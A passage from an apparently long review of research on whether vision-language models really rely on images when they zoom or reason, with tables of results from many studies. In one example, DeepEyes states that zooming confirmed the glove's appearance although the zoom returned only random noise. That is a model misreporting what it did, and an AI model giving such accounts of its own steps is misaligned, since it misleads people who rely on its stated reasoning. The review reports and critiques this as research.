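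Rewarding the model simply for zooming didn't work either. It zoomed more often, but its crops were no better and its answers often got worse. ViRL's main achievement is therefore a more accurate record of where the evidence is. Wang and colleagues didn't replace the crops to see whether the answers would change, so it is uncertain how much the model relies on them.

### Replacing the crop with a wrong one

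Liu and colleagues tested DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner by replacing each crop with another part of the same image that barely overlapped with it. They kept the model's text and had the model answer again. In a separate test, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert a mistake into the text.

With the wrong crops, DeepEyes's accuracy on V* fell by 1.05 points, or two answers out of 191. A difference this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.69), and the p-value implies that four right answers became wrong and two wrong ones became right. The mistakes in the text lowered accuracy by 13.09 points, or 25 answers. Pixel-Reasoner's accuracy fell by 1.64 points with the wrong crops and by 8.20 points with the mistakes in the text. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence in their reasoning.

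The comparison between text and crops isn't quite fair. GPT-4o had to pick a wrong option from the question and change every mention in the text to match it, so the altered text supported a particular wrong answer. A wrong crop usually just leaves out evidence without supporting any particular answer. A closer match to the altered text would be a crop edited to show a red cap where the real one is black. Still, the small effect of the wrong crops means that these models could have reached nearly the same accuracy with crops of almost anything. Replacing DeepEyes's crops with random noise lowered its accuracy by only half a point.

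To make the crops matter more, Liu and colleagues trained a model with rewards based on what they call the sufficient-component cause model (SCCM). A crop should be sufficient, meaning that someone could answer the question from it alone, and it should be no larger than necessary. The total reward is

$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{format}} + 0.5\, r_s\, r_m$$

$r_s$ is 1 if a larger VLM answers the question correctly when given the crops but not the full image, and 0 otherwise. $r_m$ is the average number of image tokens that the crops add across all sampled solutions to the question, divided by the number they add in this solution, and is capped at 2. If the average is 400 tokens, a sufficient crop of 200 tokens gets a bonus of 1 and a sufficient crop of 800 tokens gets 0.25. An insufficient crop gets no bonus, however small it is.

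The size term was essential because, without it, the model learned to request the entire image, typically twice per question. Those requests always included the evidence but defeated the purpose of zooming.

| Model | Sufficient crops, V* | Change with wrong crops, V* | Change with mistakes in text, V* | Accuracy, V* | Accuracy, HR-Bench 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 59.4% | −1.05 | −13.09 | 89.0% | 76.3% |
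| Pixel-Reasoner | 41.0% | −1.64 | −8.20 | 85.9% | 71.8% |
| SCCM | 75.9% | −3.66 | −17.80 | 91.1% | 72.5% |

SCCM produced far more sufficient crops than Pixel-Reasoner, the model whose training it builds on. Wrong crops now led to seven fewer correct answers on V*, which is a small share of the 191 questions but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.016). On HR-Bench, a benchmark of very large images, the average effect of wrong crops was still small enough to be chance. SCCM's answers also depended more on its text than Pixel-Reasoner's did, so the training didn't simply shift its reliance from text to images.

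Better crops didn't reliably lead to better answers, whatever the model or type of question. On HR-Bench 4K, for example, SCCM produced sufficient crops more often than DeepEyes (51% against 44%), but was nearly four points less accurate. A good crop can't help when the model would have answered correctly without it, and the model may misread even a good crop.

### The full image is still there

The full image remains in the context, so a model that gets a useless crop can still answer correctly from the original. Its answer is then grounded in the image, even though the crop contributed nothing. This is a strong objection to reading these results as evidence that the models ignore the image.

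For DeepEyes, the objection is largely right. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran six open models with and without their zoom tools. DeepEyes scored 83.3% on V* either way (lower than in the other studies, which used different setups), so zooming gave no benefit that a wrong crop could remove. The result shows that DeepEyes didn't need its crops for these questions, but not how carefully it examined the full image.

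The objection doesn't make DeepEyes's written reasoning any more faithful, however. In one example, DeepEyes is asked what a glove is made of. Before zooming, it writes that rubber is common for food preparation and that it will zoom in to confirm. The researchers return random noise instead of the zoomed-in image. DeepEyes then writes that the glove is indeed flexible, blue and smooth, and answers "rubber". The description may well be true of the glove in the full photograph, but DeepEyes presents it as something it confirmed by zooming in, when the zoom returned only noise.

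Other models reacted very differently when the researchers returned a random part of the photograph at every zoom. The table shows accuracy on V* in percent. For the last column, the researchers demanded an answer from any model that had used up its 12 zooms.

| Model | No tool | Own crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | |
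| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 |

Thyme's result means little, because it zoomed only about once in ten questions. The last three models often tried again when the crop didn't show what they had requested. Qwen3-VL-8B went from 1.1 zooms per question to 6.5 and reached the limit in 59% of cases, so much of its collapse came from failing to stop. The retries are still a good sign, because they depend on what the crop shows. Many models in earlier sections didn't react this way when their reasoning contradicted the image.

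Even when forced to answer, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 11 points lower with wrong crops than without a tool, so a wrong crop can evidently do harm even when the full image is available. Some of the harm may come from a context full of failed attempts rather than from missing evidence. The same model did much better when the crops were plain black, scoring 61.8% without being forced to answer. In a published example, it treats the black crop as a technical fault and goes back to the original photograph, which is what a model must do for the objection to hold.

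To isolate the effect of one crop, Wang, Peng and colleagues measured how strongly a model preferred the correct option right after a zoom. They took the probability of the correct option minus that of the most likely wrong one, and compared this gap after the real crop with the gap after a random crop. If the gap is 0.9 after the real crop and 0.3 after the random one, the real crop's content was worth 0.6. The averages on V* were:

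| Model | Zooms made when the gap already exceeded 0.95 | Value of the crop, all zooms | Value of the crop, remaining zooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 37% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Mini-o3 | 21% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64% | 0.20 | 0.55 |

Qwen3-VL-8B often zoomed when it was already nearly certain of the right answer, and the crop then made no difference. The crop mattered a great deal when the model was uncertain, which is the best evidence in these studies that a model can base its answer on what a zoom shows. Mini-o3's crops each contributed little, which suggests that its collapse with random crops had more to do with endless retries than with lost evidence.

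Wang, Peng and colleagues classify 71% of Qwen3-VL-8B's responses as "calling without looking", but this label covers both a model whose crops never affect its answer and one that checks an answer it already has right. Such checking may waste computation, but it isn't a pretence of looking. They also report that the tool's benefit is concentrated in a "calibrated" minority of responses, 21% for this model. That is partly true by definition, since a response counts as calibrated only if a crop moved the model towards the right answer and the model wasn't already nearly certain of it.

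### What models learn when they train with a zoom tool

If training with a zoom tool raises a model's score, the model may have learned to zoom better or just to answer better. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects by testing Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B repeatedly during training, each time with and without the tool. Only Qwen3-VL had learned to crop and zoom before this training. The reward depended only on the final answer.

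The difference between the two accuracies at any moment is the tool's net effect. Ma and colleagues split it into four parts:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{tool}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{no tool}} = \text{call gain} + \text{schema gain} - \text{call harm} - \text{schema harm}$$

The call gain is the number of questions that the model gets wrong without the tool and right after using it. The call harm is the number it gets right without the tool and wrong after using it. The two schema terms count such changes when the tool is available but the model doesn't call it. The schema is the tool's description in the prompt, and its presence alone can affect an answer.

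An invented case with 100 questions shows how training can raise the score without making the tool more useful:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the tool | 60 | 75 |
| Call gain | +10 | +5 |
| Schema gain | +2 | +1 |
| Call harm | −4 | −1 |
| Schema harm | −1 | 0 |
| Correct with the tool | 67 | 80 |

The model improved by 15 points without the tool and by 13 points with it (bottom row). The tool's net benefit shrank from 7 questions to 5, because it helped on 6 questions instead of 12 and hurt on 1 instead of 5.

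Each part is also a product of three shares. Before training, the model gets 40 of the 100 questions wrong without the tool. Suppose it zooms on 25 of those 40 and fixes 10 of those 25. The call gain is then 0.40 × 0.625 × 0.40 = 0.10. Call gain can therefore fall because fewer questions remain to be fixed, the model zooms on them less often, or its zooms succeed less often.

In the real results, as in this case, most of the change in both models' accuracy during training also appeared without the tool. Ma and colleagues added the size of the change in accuracy without the tool to the size of the change in the tool's net effect. The change in net effect made up 30% of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. These percentages ignore direction. Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose faster without the tool than with it, so its 22% reflects a fall in the tool's net effect rather than a contribution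 to the model's improvement.

This is probably because the model is rewarded for a right answer however it gets it. About 80% of the training questions were about high-resolution images, so a model could get more reward by learning to read the full image better. When Ma and colleagues repeated the training without the tool, the models had nearly the same accuracy when tested without it (64.4% compared with 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL, and 67.8% compared with 68.1% for Qwen3-VL). Access to the tool evidently contributed little to this part of the learning. ViRL's comparison also suggests this, since its model gained 16 points on V* with hardly any zooming.

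Training made the tool less harmful. Qwen2.5-VL made fewer mistakes caused by the mere presence of the tool's description, and zooming turned fewer of Qwen3-VL's right answers into wrong ones. A bonus of 0.1 for correct responses that used zooming made Qwen2.5-VL zoom more, which increased both the harms and the gains.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learn to coexist with the tool rather than master it. This may be a little too harsh. As a model improves, the questions it still gets wrong are the hardest ones, so a constant success rate on them can hide progress. The success rate of zooms rose substantially on the fixed set of questions that the models got wrong at the start, but it hardly rose on questions that they continued to get wrong without the tool.

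The researchers examined Qwen2.5-VL's remaining failures by hand. In 82 of 100 failures where the model hadn't zoomed, it should have. Among 99 failures after a zoom, the crop was wrong in 52, but in 37 it showed enough for a person to answer, so choosing better crops alone wouldn't fix those.

The study covers one tool and two models of similar size from the same family. It did not test tools that add information the image lacks, and larger models may learn differently.

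### Zooming in stronger models

Among the open models, the newer Qwen3-VL provides the strongest evidence that zooming helps. With its own crops, the 8-billion-parameter version reached 91.1% on V*, about the bottom of the range that Ge and colleagues obtained with correct crops. Ma and colleagues examined 187 questions that Qwen3-VL answered correctly only after zooming. In 93% of them, both the human raters and Gemini judged that the zoom had helped in a way that made sense to a person. For Qwen2.5-VL, the figure was 63% of 82 such questions.

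The benefit of zooming depends on the task. In Wang, Peng and colleagues' tests, it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 11.7 points on VisualProbe, a test of small details, but lowered it by 3.7 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite, a broader set of questions about high-resolution images.

Closed models can benefit from zooming too. *InSight-o3* (2025) paired them with a separate agent that searches the image for relevant regions. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on O3-Bench, which requires combining information from several parts of maps and charts, rose from 39.0% to 61.5%. Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy on V* rose from 80.1% to 87.6%. These gains show that the models can benefit from help finding the right regions, but not how well they would choose regions themselves.

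Wang, Peng and colleagues tested only open models, because outsiders can't alter the crops that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini make internally. Researchers could get around this with a system such as InSight-o3, in which a separate agent does the searching. They could make that agent return wrong regions and test whether the closed model detects the error, calls the agent again or goes back to the full image.

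## Accuracy with and without reasoning steps

Reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B are much better at mathematics than the original model. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports that Vision-R1 averaged 49.1% on six benchmarks of mathematics and logic, compared with 40.1% for the original model. On questions that mostly require looking carefully at an image, reasoning models often do worse than the models they were built from, and several groups have concluded that long reasoning weakens a model's visual perception.

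### Reasoning models and their base models

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with their Qwen2.5-VL base models on five benchmarks of perception and hallucination. Every reasoning model did worse overall than its base, at both 3 and 7 billion parameters. On four of the benchmarks, the researchers also grouped the models by training. The base models scored highest, models trained only with RL came next, and models trained with SFT and then RL scored lowest.

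They also built a test with 500 perception questions and 500 reasoning questions. The table gives the accuracy of nine reasoning models in percent:

| Model | Training | Perception | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-R1-3B | RL | 52.8 | 45.6 |
| Curr-ReFT-3B | SFT, then RL | 50.6 | 42.5 |
| LLM-R1-3B | RL | 48.7 | 43.8 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | RL | 63.3 | 50.4 |
| Ocean-R1-7B | RL | 62.3 | 51.8 |
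| MM-Eureka-7B | RL | 62.0 | 54.0 |
| MM-R1-7B | RL | 60.3 | 54.0 |
| OpenVLThinker-7B | SFT, then RL | 59.2 | 48.9 |
| R1-OneVision-7B | SFT, then RL | 55.7 | 44.2 |

Among the 7B models, all four trained only with RL beat the two that started with SFT. At 3B, the model that started with SFT scores between the other two. This is weak evidence against SFT, because only three models had it and the training data differs from model to model. The amount of perception data doesn't explain the scores. R1-OneVision had 80,000 perception examples, the most of any model here, and scored lowest of the 7B models, while MM-Eureka had none.

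To see whether the length of the reasoning matters, Liu, Xu and colleagues changed it within each model. In one method, they average a model's hidden states over its long responses and over its short ones. The difference at layer $\ell$ is a direction that they can add to the model's hidden states:

$$d^{\ell} = S^{\ell}_{\text{long}} - S^{\ell}_{\text{short}}, \qquad S^{\ell}_{\text{new}} = S^{\ell} + \alpha\, d^{\ell}$$

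A positive $\alpha$ lengthens the reasoning and a negative one shortens it. On most benchmarks, accuracy first rose with length and then fell, and the best length was greater for mathematics than for hallucination tests. The researchers report the same pattern when they limit the number of tokens or append "Wait" to make the model continue. This is evidence against the possibility that the peak appears only because pushing the hidden states away from their normal values, in either direction, disturbs the model.

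When the models were given an empty reasoning section, their accuracy dropped on both perception and reasoning questions. This is evidence against the view that the written steps cause the harm to perception. If a model is less accurate on perception questions than its base model, and even less accurate when it skips the reasoning, at least some of the harm probably comes from the training. The model may also have become less able to answer directly.

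### Stopping the reasoning early

To find the point at which reasoning stops helping, Tian and colleagues cut off the reasoning of R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 at commas, full stops or line breaks and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on the image, it fell by more than two points from its peak, which nearly cancelled the earlier gain. The full reasoning was not very long, averaging between 200 and 340 tokens for R1-OneVision and Vision-R1, depending on the benchmark.

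GPT-5 then sorted Vision-R1's errors by main cause, attributing 55% to misperceiving the image and 33% to faulty logic. Tian and colleagues call an error recoverable if the model would have answered correctly at any earlier cut. They report that 32.35% of the perception errors were recoverable, but elsewhere say that most were. The two statements are consistent if 32.35% is a share of all errors, which would be 59% of the perception errors.

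This measure is generous, because a model that wavers between two answers will be right at some cut or other. With a single cut, the recoverable share is much smaller:

| Share of the reasoning kept | Errors recovered |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5% |
| 40% | 5.1% |
| 60% | 8.8% |
| 80% | 7.6% |
| Any of the four | 15.4% |

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. Stopping its reasoning at the 60% mark would correct three or four of those answers, but it would also make the model miss every question it only gets right later. So the net gain is small, as the accuracy curves also show.

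Cutting the reasoning off earliest corrected the fewest errors. It should have corrected the most if the model steadily lost track of the image from the first sentence. More likely, the model often needs some reasoning to reach the right answer and then sometimes switches to a wrong one.

### Whether models forget the image

Tian and colleagues attribute the late errors to "visual forgetting", in which the model relies less on the image as its text grows. Part of their evidence is that attention to the image declines, though some decline would occur in any long text. To counter the forgetting, they tried inserting either the image again or a sentence such as "I have to look back" at four points in the reasoning. Over ten benchmarks, VLAA-Thinker's average rose from 51.7% to 53.2% with the image and to 52.3% with the sentence. The small effect of the sentence agrees with Fan and colleagues'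 finding that a promise to check the figure hardly changes anything.

A more direct test uses short claims about the image, half of them false, such as "The bus sits on a black flatbed trailer." The researchers interrupted Qwen2.5-VL-7B at different points in its reasoning and had it judge a claim with yes or no. The claims were unrelated to the question, so the model couldn't rely on what it had already written. Its accuracy fell as the reasoning went on and ended near 50%, no better than guessing. The interruption itself may have caused part of the decline. The prompt hadn't told the model to expect such claims, and switching tasks may have become harder the longer it worked on one problem.

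The researchers then turned this test into a training method, vision-anchored policy optimisation (VAPO). It adds a perception reward to GRPO:

$$R = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{format}} + 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[r_{\text{acc}} = 1] \cdot r_{\text{perc}}$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perc}}$, is the weighted share of 20 claims that the model judges correctly. A claim at the end of the reasoning has about 4.5 times the weight of one at the start. The term counts only if the final answer is right, because otherwise a model could earn the reward with hardly any reasoning.

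After this training, the model judged about 90% of the claims correctly throughout its reasoning, and its accuracy no longer fell towards the end. It averaged 55.9% over the ten benchmarks, compared with 51.5% for GRPO without the claims. In a smaller run, claims that a model could judge without looking at the image raised accuracy by only 0.8 points, compared with 3.5 for visual claims. Rewarding attention to the image instead of correct judgements raised accuracy by just 0.2 points. The model improved because it practised seeing the image correctly in the middle of a solution, and rewarding attention seems to be a poor substitute for that practice.

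### Spatial questions

Spatial questions depend on the image even when the reasoning is simple. Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, tested 17 models on 13 benchmarks of such questions, once with a prompt to reason first and once without it. The table gives average accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and eight reasoning models built on it:

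| Model | Reasoning first | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.7 | 62.7 |
| R1-OneVision | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Vision-R1 | 58.9 | 59.6 |
| ViGoRL | 60.7 | 62.5 |
| VL-Rethinker | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| TreeVGR | 61.1 | 62.6 |
| GThinker | 62.5 | 39.4 |
| ThinkLite | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Vision-G1 | 63.3 | 62.9 |

GThinker's low score for direct answers comes from malformed output. The other seven reasoning models scored 0.8 points higher on average without reasoning, a much smaller difference than the base model's 3 points.

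Kancheti and colleagues stress that seven of the eight reasoning models failed to beat their base models, which is true when the base models answer directly. When the base models also reason first, six of the eight reasoning models beat them. Training therefore seems to have improved the models' written reasoning on spatial questions, but generally not enough to beat a base model that answers directly. The two models that lost in both comparisons, R1-OneVision and Vision-R1, were trained to imitate worked solutions to image problems before reinforcement learning.

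Reasoning first also made the base model more likely to invent things. When the researchers replaced every image with a grey one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose that option 76% of the time when it answered directly and 43% of the time when it reasoned first.

Prompting five GPT models to reason had little effect on their accuracy. The largest change was a loss of 1.2 points for GPT-5-nano, and GPT-4o gained 0.5. Kancheti and colleagues suggest that these models lose less accuracy because they write less, about 350 characters for GPT-5-mini compared with 3,600 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. But GPT-5 models can also reason before their visible text begins, so they may have reasoned even when giving "direct" answers.

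### When the answer follows the sentence

*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) offers a different explanation for such losses. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B is shown two overlapping shapes and asked whether the hexagon is in front. When it answers directly, its answer changes if the shapes swap places. When it reasons first, it writes that the hexagon is on top in both pictures and answers yes to both. The model bases its answer on what it wrote, even though the image is still available.

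To rule out forgetting, Zhang replaced the reasoning with neutral text of the same length in a completed turn. Accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of direct answering in all eight models tested, while real reasoning lowered accuracy in six of them by between 1.4 and 9.2 points. Showing the image again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points. So neither the amount of text nor a lack of access to the image explains the losses in these models.

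This can be reconciled with the modest success Tian and colleagues had in showing the model the image again. They showed it during the reasoning, when it could still keep the model from writing something false, whereas Zhang showed it after the model had already written the false sentence.

Zhang splits the effect of reasoning into two parts:

$$\text{accuracy after reasoning} - \text{direct accuracy} = (W - D) + A$$

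$D$ is the model's direct accuracy, $W$ is how often the spatial relation it writes is true, and $A$ is what it gains or loses between the relation and the final answer. The equation holds for responses that state a relation. The table shows accuracy in percent on 1,600 questions about overlapping shapes, where neither size nor height in the picture gives the answer away:

| Model | Direct answer | Written relation | Answer after reasoning |
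|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96.3 | 90.6 | 90.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 88.2 | 93.0 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 79.6 | 77.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.7 | 76.9 | 68.4 |

Qwen3-VL-32B loses accuracy when it writes out its reasoning, because the sentences it writes are less accurate than its direct answers. The relations Molmo-7B-D writes are more accurate than its direct answers, but it then draws the wrong conclusion from them. After the true sentence "F is in front of K", it correctly answered a question in the same words 99% of the time, but it answered "Is K behind F?" correctly only 17% of the time.

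InternVL3-8B gained from reasoning here because its direct answers were poor. In 85% of them, it named the lower shape as the closer one. This shortcut doesn't help on this test, and the model relied on it less when it reasoned. On another test, the shape in front was always the larger one, so a model could do well by picking the larger shape. Reasoning lowered InternVL3-8B's accuracy on that test from 91% to 67%. Whether reasoning helps can therefore depend on whether a shortcut works on the benchmark.

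Reasoning also had mixed effects on questions about photographs. On average, it lowered the models' accuracy by about 7 points on one set of depth questions and raised it by almost 9 points on questions about height. Across all 767 questions, no model's change in accuracy was clearly different from zero.

These losses are poor evidence of imitation. Qwen3-VL-32B's answers agreed with the relation it had written in almost every case, so the step did determine the answer, which is why the model lost accuracy. If the written reasoning had not affected its answers, it would have kept its 96%. A gain is equally poor evidence of faithful reasoning, since Zhou and colleagues' instruction-tuned model also became more accurate while writing trivial steps. Accuracy is useful for deciding whether a model should reason first on a given kind of question, but it doesn't show whether the steps produced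 the answer.

The newest closed models show no such loss of accuracy. On 576 questions about harder pictures of overlapping shapes, visible reasoning changed the accuracy of six models by between −1.6 points (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) and +1.9 points (GPT-6-Astra), and none of the losses was statistically significant. Most of these models also do hidden reasoning before a "direct" answer, so this comparison mainly shows that adding visible steps doesn't reduce accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra did about equally well at their lowest reasoning settings.

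Zhang also gave these models their own earlier reasoning together with a picture in which the shapes had swapped places. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon followed the new picture about as closely as when they answered directly. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 mostly followed their old text, but they ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain the difference better than the models themselves do. Even Claude was better at noticing a changed picture than at correcting itself. In 17 cases, the sentence it had written was false for the original picture, and it gave the wrong answer in at least 9 of them even though it could still see that picture.

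### Separate tests of perception after training

In geometry, reward training raises models' scores on simple questions about what a picture shows, which suggests that it doesn't make them see less well. Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, built 926 geometry problems from lists of formal facts, such as the size of an angle or which points lie on one line. From each list they produced a diagram, a complete description in words, and about seven perception questions, each about a single fact ("Which angle has measure of 50?", with two angles to choose from).

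A model has trouble with perception if it fails the perception questions but solves the problem from the description, and trouble with reasoning if it passes the perception questions but fails with the description. Some models pass both tests and still fail to solve the problem from the diagram.

RL improved the perception scores in every family of models tested. SFT on solutions to text-only problems improved them too, but SFT on solutions to problems with images did not. The scores on the full problems follow a similar pattern. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and, in the last column, how often a model gave the same answer to different versions of a diagram, for example rotated or relabelled ones:

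| Model | Problem in words | Problem with diagram | Same answer across versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.9 | 33.2 | 31.0 |
| VL-Rethinker (RL) | 41.1 | 35.7 | 37.3 |
| ShareVL-R1 (RL) | 42.1 | 35.4 | 41.3 |
| R1-OneVision (SFT) | 36.7 | 29.8 | 24.0 |
| R1-OneVision (SFT, then RL) | 35.9 | 32.0 | 28.5 |

Chung and colleagues write that trained models consistently surpass their base models, but R1-OneVision stayed slightly below its base even after RL. They also note that the copied solutions can be short and the problems easy. Vision-R1's examples average about 820 tokens, and models solve 96% of the problems, compared with about 8,200 tokens and 75% for a leading text-only collection. Easy examples may therefore explain the harm from SFT on image problems, including in the training comparisons of early 2025.

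Surprisingly, training on text improves perception. The researchers suggest that it teaches models to reconsider a first impression. In two models trained this way, "wait" was more common in answers that had become correct through training than in answers that had been correct all along. However, the questions a model originally got wrong are usually harder, and hard questions may make models hesitate more whether or not it helps.

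As models improved at perception and reasoning, a larger share of their remaining errors were on problems where they had passed separate tests of each skill. They could read every fact and could solve the problem from a description, but they couldn't do both together.

### Why the results differ

Both Liu, Xu and colleagues and Chung and colleagues found that models do worst at perception after SFT on solutions to image problems, and better with RL alone. They disagree about whether RL alone makes a model's perception better or worse than its base model's.

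The tasks probably explain much of this. A model has to read labelled angles and lengths to be rewarded for solving a geometry problem, and the geometry perception questions test the same skill. It gets no such practice in counting people in a photograph. The measures also differ. A question with two options has one definite answer, while many of the hallucination tests call for a free response, and a model that writes more has more chances to include something false.

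The test conditions can matter even more. Two of the studies ran the same models on V* and on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, with these results in percent:

| Model | V*, Tian | V*, Kancheti | RealWorldQA, Tian | RealWorldQA, Kancheti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.4 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 69.0 |
| R1-OneVision | 73.5 | 54.2 | 65.7 | 49.9 |
| Vision-R1 | 74.1 | 78.2 | 66.8 | 67.4 |

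Tian and colleagues found that both reasoning models, R1-OneVision and Vision-R1, beat the base model on V* and RealWorldQA, but in tests by Kancheti and colleagues both scored below it. The two groups' V* scores for R1-OneVision differ by 19 points, far more than most of the effects in dispute. Its developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning, so the groups may have tested different ones. For Vision-R1, changing the base model's prompt can be enough to reverse the result. When Kancheti and colleagues had the base model reason before answering, it scored 76.3% on V* and 63.1% on RealWorldQA, below Vision-R1 on both.

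A difference of one or two points in accuracy between a reasoning model and its base is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning unless the same researchers ran both models with comparable prompts. Comparisons within one model, such as Zhang's, are better evidence because only the reasoning changes.

### Generated pictures as reasoning steps

If the problem is that a sentence replaces the image, a model might do better by reasoning in pictures. Some newer models can generate images between pieces of text, so they could draw the state of a puzzle after each move. *MENTISOCULI* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments with such pictures as partly successful, with inconsistent gains on multi-step tasks.

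The researchers designed five kinds of puzzle that are easier to solve by eye than in words. In one, the solver predicts where the holes will be when a folded and punched sheet of paper is opened. In another, Rush Hour, the solver moves blocking vehicles so that a red car can leave a car park. Each kind has five levels, requiring one to five steps, with 30 problems per level.

Models that drew pictures generally did no better than those that reasoned in text. The image-generating versions of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 often scored below the text-only versions. By the fifth level, all models were at or below chance. Two video models, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, had to solve Rush Hour by generating a video of the moves, and neither ever did better than chance. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-32B to insert learned visual tokens into its reasoning instead of full pictures. The best version beat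 the text-only models at the second and third levels of Rush Hour, but fine-tuning on text alone gave much of the same benefit.

With 30 problems per level, only large differences would show up clearly. The image-generating versions of Gemini are also separate models, so their lower scores may not come from the drawing. A better-controlled test would have one model solve the same problems with and without drawing.

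The models could plan. When Zeller and colleagues described Rush Hour in words and coordinates, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well as people who saw the picture. However, the comparison group was only five doctoral students, two of whom co-wrote the paper.

Drawing errors accumulate. If a model draws each step correctly 80% of the time, it gets five in a row right only 33% of the time, and each wrong picture misleads the model at the next step. To test how much these errors matter, Zeller and colleagues gave the models correct pictures of the intermediate steps. Accuracy rose on all the tasks, so faulty drawings explain some of the failures. But on most tasks the models still made poor use of the correct pictures, so better drawing alone would not be enough.

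## What close reading of the written steps reveals

A model can describe an image wrongly and still answer correctly, so some researchers grade each written step separately. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) includes an example about two solutions drawn with their dissolved particles. The model counts five particles in solution A and four in solution B, then answers that A has more. One of the two counts is marked as false. If A actually contains six particles, the answer is still right, but if B contains six, the miscount makes the answer wrong.

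### Separating descriptions from inferences

Uppaal and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet to grade the reasoning of four 7B models, all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained with RL. The judge first describes the image for itself. It then labels each sentence of the reasoning as perception, if it describes the image, or as reasoning, if it infers something further. It also decides whether each perception sentence is true of the image. Uppaal and colleagues call a false one "unfaithful", which says nothing about whether the sentence influenced the answer. Their unfaithful perception rate is

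$$\text{UPR} = \frac{\text{false perception sentences}}{\text{perception sentences}}$$

In the particle example, the rate is one in two, or 50%. The calculation leaves out the two sentences that only compare the solutions, so a model can score a perfect 0% and still draw absurd conclusions from what it sees.

For ThinkLite-VL, the rate was 8.4% on MMVP, a set of 300 perception questions, and 13.4% on the perception questions of another benchmark, MMEvalPro. Its accuracy was 35% on MMVP and 79% on MMEvalPro, so the model described images more truthfully on the benchmark where its accuracy was far lower. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, but the comparison still shows that accuracy is a poor substitute for reading the steps.

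To check Claude's judgments, two of the researchers graded 300 of ThinkLite-VL's rationales by hand. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude scored 0.93 for the number of perception sentences and 0.69 for the number of false ones. By the usual standard, 0.69 is acceptable but not impressive, and agreement on false sentences was only 0.56 for science questions. The comparison is also lenient, because the graders recorded only how many sentences were false in each rationale, so Claude could flag the wrong sentence and still agree with them.

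This kind of grading can show that a description is false, but a true description doesn't prove that the model used the image, since models can write plausible descriptions of images they never received.

### Grading with rules

In physics, a program can do some of the grading. Bourigault (2026), in *World Models in Words*, had seven VLMs answer questions about diagrams of systems such as collisions, circuits and lenses. The models had to fill in a fixed form: the initial state, what changes and by which law, the resulting state, and the answer. A program compares the stated facts with the known ones and checks that the parts are consistent with each other. If a model writes that the net force points right and that the object accelerates to the left, the program marks the steps as invalid even when the answer is correct.

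| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers with invalid steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60% | 33% |
| InternVL3-78B | 58% | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42% | 42% |

The last column is a share of correct answers only. Stronger models do better, but nearly a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's correct answers still came with impossible or misread physics.

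Some of these errors are the program's own mistakes. It recognises directions by keywords and lists "accelerates" as positive and "downward" as negative, so a correct remark that a ball accelerates downward matches both lists. Two people independently graded 400 of the traces. About 84% of the program's labels agreed with theirs, and it found 78% of the labels they assigned. False alarms and misses of that size would largely cancel out, so the overall rates are probably about right, but individual verdicts are less reliable.

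Bourigault then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer valid traces over copies with a single planted error. The share of its traces with a valid physical change rose from 30% to 41%, but accuracy rose only from 42% to 44%, so a model can evidently learn to write better physics without getting many more questions right. Liu and colleagues had found something similar with zooming, where better crops didn't reliably produce better answers.

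### Rewriting the false sentences

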